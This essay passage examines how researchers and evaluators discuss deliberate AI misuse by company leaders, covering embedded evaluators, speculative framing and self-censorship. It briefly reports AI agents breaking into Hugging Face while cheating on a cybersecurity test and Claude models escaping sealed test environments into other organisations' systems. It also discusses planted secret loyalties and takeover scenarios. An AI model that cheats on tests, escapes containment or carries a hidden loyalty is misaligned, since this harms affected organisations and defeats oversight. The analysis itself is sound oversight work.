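Authors who publish their own work can arrange some of the checking themselves. They can ask a sceptic from another field to read a draft, and send the company the passages about it with a deadline for corrections. This lets the company correct mistakes but not stop publication. Legal protection is harder to arrange. An author who publishes on a blog has no publisher's lawyer to cut names from the post, but also no publisher to share the legal costs if the company sues.

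### What companies disclosed in 2026

Companies do publish embarrassing facts about themselves. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then entered other organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both as cases of AI systems doing things their developers hadn't intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that further admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

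These reports concern faults in models and in how companies tested them, not what the companies wanted. Even the argument about who was to blame has stayed within those limits. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had told Congress its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a position Anthropic later walked back. Under either explanation, the company was careless in configuring a test or failed to train its model properly, but did not mean to attack anyone.

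California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If he is right, OpenAI was negligent, or knowingly indifferent if its managers understood the danger and carried on. He hasn't proved it, but a court can order OpenAI to produce internal documents, which no outside researcher can do.

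The disclosures are evidence that AI companies will sometimes publish news that damages them, but very weak evidence that they would report misuse by their own leaders. A company that reports a runaway agent warns other developers and shows that it takes safety seriously. To publish a report on misuse by its chief executive, it would probably need the chief executive's approval.

### Embedded evaluators

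After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside them. Amodei promised first, and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered evaluators "employee-like access". This could matter a great deal for research on deliberate misuse, because most proof of intent is in records that only insiders can see. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators could speak directly to employees, assess how the company operates and follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys its models. Those decisions would include a chief executive's order to bias a model.

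Until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish in their negotiations with them, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies were worried about trade secrets.

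On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. The main arrangements are:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, after narrow redactions |
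| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, and its monitoring systems | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A report on released models only, after redactions |
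| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the published terms explicitly permits or forbids evaluators to examine how a company's leaders use its models. Anthropic's terms come closest to allowing it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its practices, and a leader's misuse of a model would count as such a practice. However, METR's six staff have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, who may not see what the chief executive asks a model to do. METR also can't see legally privileged information, so an executive could keep some records from it by involving the company's lawyers.

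The evaluators at OpenAI have narrower questions, mostly about misalignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. If a chief executive had ordered a model to favour him, the model would be doing what its developer's leader intended, and Apollo could truthfully report that it had found no subversion. DeepMind's definition of misuse also leaves out this case.

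Evaluators might still come across such a case by accident. Apollo will see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, where a planted loyalty could leave traces. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will be able to read many transcripts and the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can't publish any results about internal models, and a secret loyalty in one of these could serve much of its purpose before anyone outside the company encountered it. OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see more, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

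The rules on talking to employees are worse for studying deliberate misuse. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore know about the contact before such an employee could report an executive. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, where an order to change a model might well appear.

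Some of OpenAI's staff have another reason to be careful. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company fired three employees who worked on safety for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. He has an obvious grievance, but the dismissals could have made colleagues afraid even if OpenAI didn't intend to retaliate.

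One part of the Transluce agreement would stop executives from keeping a discovery from the OpenAI Foundation's board by calling it confidential. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take a dispute directly to that committee if executives don't resolve it. The public would still depend on the committee to act.

Earlier reviews give some idea of how companies use their right to redact. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to disclose what it found in its first work on GPT-4 and Claude. By October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the power to veto their review for METR but removed nothing and changed none of their conclusions.

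The following month, however, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared without some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz quotes METR saying so in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

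Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish a conclusion it might not have liked. But redaction would do more damage to a finding about intent than to METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving, which readers can give some weight because METR has a record of making such estimates. Readers shouldn't believe that a named executive meant to harm people just because an evaluator says so and the proof is confidential. Sutherland withheld names, but his readers could still see the evidence.

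Evaluators could avoid some of this difficulty by asking every company the same routine questions, such as who has used versions of the model without the usual safeguards, who approved each change to its training, and whether any executive bypassed the normal approvals. Nobody would have to suspect a particular person, and if a company refused to answer, evaluators could report the refusal without revealing anything confidential.

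## Speculative framing as sound method or self-censorship

Speculative framing presents a harm as a hypothetical future case, without naming a real company or alleging a real act. Authors can use it to discuss what an AI company might do without accusing any particular company, much as an evaluator can by asking every company the same questions.

Speculative framing suits a danger that hasn't happened yet, but an author might also use it because she has evidence against a real company and is afraid to present it. That would be self-censorship, which means leaving out or softening a claim she thinks is supported, for fear of the consequences of stating it. An author who leaves out a name because she has no evidence isn't censoring herself. Either author could write that a chief executive might secretly train a model to favour him, and readers couldn't tell from the sentence whether she named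 no one out of fear or for lack of evidence.

### Invented companies and disclaimers

The most elaborate example is the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story about the unnamed head of a fictional company called OpenBrain. It begins by listing its assumptions, which are that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend but nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company is far ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. It leaves readers to decide how dubious the last assumption is, and adds that "any resemblance to real people is coincidental".

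Members of the team also put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI doesn't take over first. After the story, they warn readers not to rely too heavily on this one scenario, since the culprit could also be a head of state or a small group.

Some real people do appear. Xi Jinping has a small part, and a footnote quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Sutskever warned against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email is evidence that people at OpenAI worried about a dictatorship, but not that anyone planned one.

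80,000 Hours also invents a company, Apex AI, for the scenario in its profile of power concentration. It says that the companies and institutions are made up and that it has no particular real-world actors in mind, though it uses the real names of the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, usually refers to people by their jobs, such as "the CEO" or "the head of state". In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode later released by The Cognitive Revolution, he said he would be very surprised if anyone was planning a coup. This fits his view that a leader is more likely to gain power gradually than to plan a coup from the start.

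Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, had a more personal reason for a disclaimer. He asked whether the head of alignment at an AI company would be in a great position to plant a secret loyalty, and mentioned Jan Leike of Anthropic, whom he called a friend of the podcast. He said he didn't want to cast aspersions on anyone in that job, and later said the same about anyone he might know on such teams. Filan had no evidence against Leike, so he wasn't holding anything back, but discussing how someone could abuse a job is clearly awkward when a friend has that job.

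Davidson was more willing to name a company. In the same conversation, he imagined a future in which somebody tests GPT-7, by then an old model, and discovers that OpenAI gave it a secret loyalty. Nobody could mistake this for an allegation, because GPT-7 didn't exist. Authors can therefore use real names in a case that is obviously hypothetical.

### "Power grabs" and "power concentration"

80,000 Hours advises people who work on the subject to use less adversarial language so that their work doesn't backfire. For example, it says "power grabs" seems spicier than "power concentration". Loud warnings could give people ideas, start a scramble for power, or provoke opposition from those who stand to gain from concentrated power.

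This advice is meant to protect the public rather than the author's career. It could still lead to self-censorship if an author thinks "power grab" is the right description but avoids it because of what might follow. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that keeping quiet to prevent harm could be laudable, but that nobody knows whether scientists predict the harm accurately. 80,000 Hours gives no evidence that the word "grab" makes a scramble more likely, so its advice is a guess, though authors usually lose little by following it.

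The two terms also mean different things. Power can become concentrated without anybody grabbing it, for instance if one company grows much richer than the others, so "power concentration" is the more accurate name for the whole subject. But it is a poor description of what happens when a chief executive orders that an AI be given a secret loyalty, because it leaves out what he did. Changing "he seized power" to "power became concentrated" removes any mention of who did it. 80,000 Hours avoids this in its profile by using "power grabs" for deliberate acts and "power concentration" for the overall result.

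### One claim in three forms

Meta's rules for its chatbots, which Reuters obtained in 2025 and Meta confirmed were authentic, make it possible to compare three ways of writing about the same conduct:

- Named, with evidence: staff at Meta approved rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.
- By role: managers at an AI company could approve rules that allow its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.
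- Fictional: at Fernleigh, an invented company, the head of product learns that teenagers stay longer when the chatbot flirts, so she approves a rule that allows it.

| Form | What the author is committed to | What would prove her wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named, with evidence | The rules existed and Meta's staff approved them | Proof that the document was forged or that nobody approved it |
| By role | Managers could do this and nothing reliably stops them | A safeguard at AI companies that would stop them |
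| Fictional | The events could plausibly follow one another | A reason why one of the steps wouldn't happen |

The named version exposes its author to the most risk, since Meta could demand a correction or sue if it were false. It is also quite narrow, and omits the staff's reasons for approving the rules, which the document doesn't establish.

The version by role would still be worth discussing if the Meta document turned out to be a forgery. But saying that something "could" happen is a weak claim, because almost anything could. The claim becomes useful only when the author names the missing safeguard, such as a requirement that someone outside the product team approve such a rule. Others can then check whether real companies have it.

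The Fernleigh version seems to commit its author to the least, but it adds a motive that Reuters did not report at Meta. A reader who recognises Meta in Fernleigh may believe Meta had that motive. An author could use fiction this way to suggest something she couldn't prove, and the company would find it hard to reply without seeming to recognise itself. The invented name might not protect her in court if readers could easily tell which company she meant.

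An author can use all three forms in one text if readers can tell where each one ends. The AI Futures Project makes this fairly clear by putting Sutskever's email in a footnote rather than in the story.

### When leaving out names makes sense

A coup by an AI company has hardly any precedent, so people who study the possibility need scenarios. Davidson told AXRP that this lack of precedent made corporate coups a more speculative idea than coups by generals or heads of state. The nearest cases he could think of involved rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in the original "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. His explanations were that a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and that several suppliers would have to conspire. Working through a scenario shows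 why both obstacles might disappear if AI operated the weapons and one company supplied all of that AI.

A threat model doesn't need to name a culprit. A rule that several people must approve every change to a model's training is useful whoever runs the company. Naming one untrustworthy chief executive could weaken the case for such a rule, because it would suggest that other companies don't need it.

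Naming somebody without proof is also unfair. A chief executive can show that he didn't give a particular order on a particular day, but he can't show that he would never attempt a coup. He may never fully recover from a false accusation.

### What readers lose without names

If an author writes that "a leading AI company" hid the results of a safety test, other researchers can't repeat the test and the company can't correct mistakes. Every other leading company also comes under suspicion.

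The 2014 study of Volkswagen's emissions suggests a partial remedy. The report didn't name the cars, but two of them had been tested at the Californian regulator's laboratory, so the regulator could identify them. An author who can't safely publish a name can still give it to someone with the power to investigate, though the public would learn less than if the name were published.

Scenarios set in the future can also distract from what companies are doing now. Someone who read only about OpenBrain and Apex AI might conclude that deliberate misuse by AI companies is a problem for the next decade. Researchers can already measure whether chatbots manipulate their users or favour their makers, and a company could be making its chatbot do either on purpose.

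A more troubling possibility is that authors hedge according to how powerful somebody is, whatever the evidence, but fear of powerful people doesn't explain very well whom Davidson named in interviews. On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson named Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as leaders who probably have sophisticated justifications for what they do, but didn't name the chief executive who plants a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company is more likely than Xi or Putin to decide whether a researcher in California gets her next job. But Xi and Putin already visibly hold highly concentrated power, whereas no chief executive is known to have planted a secret loyalty. On AXRP, Davidson also said that Donald Trump had run into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests, and an American president is more powerful than any chief executive.

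### An older dispute about speculation

Philosophers were arguing about speculative framing long before the OpenBrain scenario. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists for debating what nanotechnology might do to human beings, such as making them immortal or connecting their minds to machines. He described how a sentence can start with something that might happen and end with a consequence that needs attention now, by which point readers have forgotten that the premise was hypothetical.

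One of Nordmann's examples comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that link brains to computers. Paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the minutes, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that people treat this kind of extrapolation as a near certainty without asking whether the trend has any reason to continue.

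He thought this mattered because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to implausible futures have less left for the present. He contrasted the enhancement debate with the response to global warming, where people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then for ways to slow it, and where, he wrote, nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. He wanted ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a promised future, and to examine the promises and funding decisions that scientists were already making.

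Nordmann's criticism applies to the OpenBrain story in one respect. The story comes with an open statement of its assumptions, which is more than many of his targets offered. But once the narrative begins, it has to present everything as though it happened, mostly with a date attached. A reader who remembers the chief executive's scheme but forgets the assumptions has lost the "if" in the way Nordmann described. Fiction in general has this weakness, and the warning at the end only partly makes up for it.

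Defenders of speculative ethics replied that if ethicists discussed only what was likely or already happening, scientists would have no guidance while they could still change course. They also argued that a terrible enough outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely. On this view, how speculative a question is matters less than how much good comes from answering it.

One of Nordmann's examples supports his opponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any forecast for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption. Nordmann objected that failing to rule something out isn't a good enough reason to take it seriously. His logic was sound, but 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. For automating all human occupations, the survey's 50% date was 2116, so the researchers' answers depended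 heavily on the wording. If ethicists had ignored advanced AI until the evidence satisfied Nordmann, they would have started very late.

Later writers have tried to set conditions for speculation instead of rejecting it. Grunwald, who writes about the ethics of technology, accepts speculation if authors make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering, though he doesn't think it counts as applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that imagined, idealised technologies can teach people about theory but can't support practical recommendations. If this rule is right, the AI Futures Project shouldn't have followed its story with proposals for transparency and tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at AI companies.

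The Oxford Martin School's rule seems too strict here. Readers should be wary of proposals that depend on the details of an imagined technology, but some proposals depend on facts about companies today. For example, it can already be hard for outsiders to learn what a chief executive does with his company's models, so there is a case for transparency even if nothing like OpenBrain ever exists.

Another reason to speculate, given in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, is that it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unvoiced. This is especially relevant to corporate misuse. An engineer who would never ask whether her own chief executive might plant a secret loyalty can ask whether the chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain might. If her colleagues then agree that nothing at their own company would prevent the same thing, they have found a real weakness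 without accusing their boss of anything. In this case, speculative framing would help people get around self-censorship.

### What researchers leave out

The sociologist Joanna Kempner led the best-known studies of how scientists censor themselves. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005) reported on 41 interviews with researchers, which Frickel and colleagues later used in *Undone Science*. There were also ten pilot interviews, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* CBS News reported that half of the 41 researchers felt constrained by formal limits, and that even more said informal or unspoken rules affected them.

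The 41 researchers studied came from seven fields. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* lists computer science among them, along with others such as genetics and the study of drug and alcohol abuse. A sample that small, spread across so many fields, can't support any conclusion about computer scientists in particular.

The later study, Kempner's *The Chilling Effect* (2008), has firmer numbers. In 2003, several members of Congress and a Christian lobby group, the Traditional Values Coalition, attacked a set of research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists whose grants were attacked and collected survey answers from 82.

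About half of the scientists in *The Chilling Effect* said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. Four had changed jobs. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* reports that the words they avoided included "gay", "AIDS", "needle exchange" and "harm reduction". About 10% of the scientists instead became more committed to finishing and publicising their research.

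In *'Chilling Effect'*, Cox (2008) reported for ABC News that Kempner approached 157 scientists and 112 responded. That total combines interviews and survey responses, so it may count some people twice. The survey alone had a response rate of about 52%. Scientists upset by the attack may have been more willing to reply, which would make self-censorship look more common than it was.

Twice as many scientists changed their wording as gave up a topic. Someone who studies needle exchange without using the term is still doing the research, and so is an author who writes "power concentration" instead of "power grab". But the work will be harder to find, and a funder who searches its own grants for "needle exchange" will underestimate how much of this research it has paid for.

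These scientists changed their behaviour even though none of them lost a grant. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a company could make them more cautious without punishing anybody, and a count of dismissals and lawsuits would miss most of the effect.

The percentages don't carry over to AI. Kempner studied people who had already come under public attack, and most AI researchers haven't. The attackers were politicians and campaigners who objected to research on sex and drugs. An AI company that disliked a study of its conduct could refuse the researcher a job or access to its models, but it couldn't usually cut off her government grant. These pressures could produce more self-censorship than Kempner found, or less.

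Surveys of other researchers don't settle this. Bo and colleagues' survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics didn't ask about accusations against companies. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 paper by Clark and 38 co-authors, cites a national survey of American academics across all subjects, in which 4% to 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. The paper also describes self-protection as a main motive for censorship by scientists, according to Social Science Space's *A Behavioral Scientist's Take on the Dangers of Self-Censorship in Science* (2024).

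Someone could repeat Kempner's study with the nonprofit groups that received subpoenas from OpenAI in 2025. Like the NIH scientists, their staff can say what they stopped writing afterwards. Interviews with similar groups that OpenAI did not subpoena would help show how much of the change the subpoenas caused.

### Telling method from fear

Even a perfect survey wouldn't show whether a particular author was afraid. To judge a particular text, readers can ask:

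- Would the author hedge in the same way about a foreign state or a misaligned AI, if the evidence were equally good?
- Would the hedge survive a change of funder?
- Does the text say what evidence would confirm or refute the claim?

The first question's condition that the evidence be equally good is essential. An author who writes that Putin controls Russia and that a chief executive might one day control a country has far more evidence about Putin, so her caution about chief executives isn't timidity.

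The question about funders is the hardest to answer, because readers usually see only what the author wrote for the funder she had. They can sometimes compare her work before and after she changed funders, or with work on the same subject by authors who had different funders.

The question about evidence works because people who speculate to learn should want others to check the result, while people who are afraid may prefer that nobody looks too closely. Davidson does fairly well on this test. His 10% estimate on AXRP had no time period, but the host of The Cognitive Revolution reports it in their episode as roughly 10% over 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. Thirty years without the event wouldn't refute a 10% forecast, but Davidson also named the sign he thinks matters most, how good AI becomes at AI research, and people can track that now.

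The OpenBrain story does well on the first question. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, also takes place at OpenBrain, and in one of its endings misaligned AI escapes human control. So the group didn't invent a company just to avoid offending chief executives. The story names Xi and not the American president, but Xi appears after the 2028 election, whose winner nobody could know. Xi also isn't the plotter, so naming him doesn't accuse him of anything.

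It is harder to tell whether the story would have changed with a different funder. The authors wrote it through a training programme for alignment researchers, so to judge this a reader would have to know who paid for the programme and what those donors think of OpenAI. The Sutskever email is some evidence that the authors weren't afraid of offending OpenAI, since they would probably have left it out if they were.

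The story can be only partly tested against evidence. Readers can check its assumptions one at a time, and the authors say what would make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, such as a government-coordinated slowdown. But the odds of 2% to 20% have no end date. The authors also concede that a chief executive who uses AI to take power and an AI that uses a chief executive would look "basically identical from the outside", so an observer might see the predicted events and still not know whether the story's explanation was right. This limit on what anyone could observe would exist no matter how brave the authors were.

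80,000 Hours' profile does worse on the first question. 80,000 Hours prefers "power concentration" for what people might do, but calls the equivalent danger from machines "power-seeking AI takeover" and doesn't suggest a gentler name. An innocent explanation is that warnings about executives could provoke them, whereas a misaligned AI that doesn't exist yet can't be provoked. This fits the reasons 80,000 Hours gives, but a desire to stay on good terms with AI companies would produce the same wording.

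One comparison is relevant to the question about funders. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, also worked on Forethought's report, which has the much blunter word "coups" in its title. Her language was milder in the profile, but the profile covers a broader subject, including ways that power could become concentrated without a coup, and it addresses people choosing a career. She also had two co-authors at Forethought. With so many differences, nobody can tell whether the organisation affected her choice of words.

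The profile does better on evidence. It says extreme power concentration would be less likely if, for example, AI research doesn't speed up much once AI systems do it, or competition keeps many companies close together. It also says that an AI adviser might favour its maker either because the company trained it to or because nobody thought carefully about its training. Leaving both explanations open is reasonable when the evidence doesn't distinguish them.

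Neither text appears self-censored, but the tests can't rule it out. Whether an author censored herself depends on what she believed and why she chose her words, which outsiders find as hard to prove as a company's beliefs and motives. Drafts would be the best evidence. Readers know what Sutherland's publisher removed from *White Collar Crime* only because the uncut version eventually appeared.

Authors could spare readers some of this guesswork by explaining why they left out names. Readers would draw very different conclusions from "I have no evidence about any real company" than from "my lawyer advised me to remove the name," and neither sentence would identify anyone.
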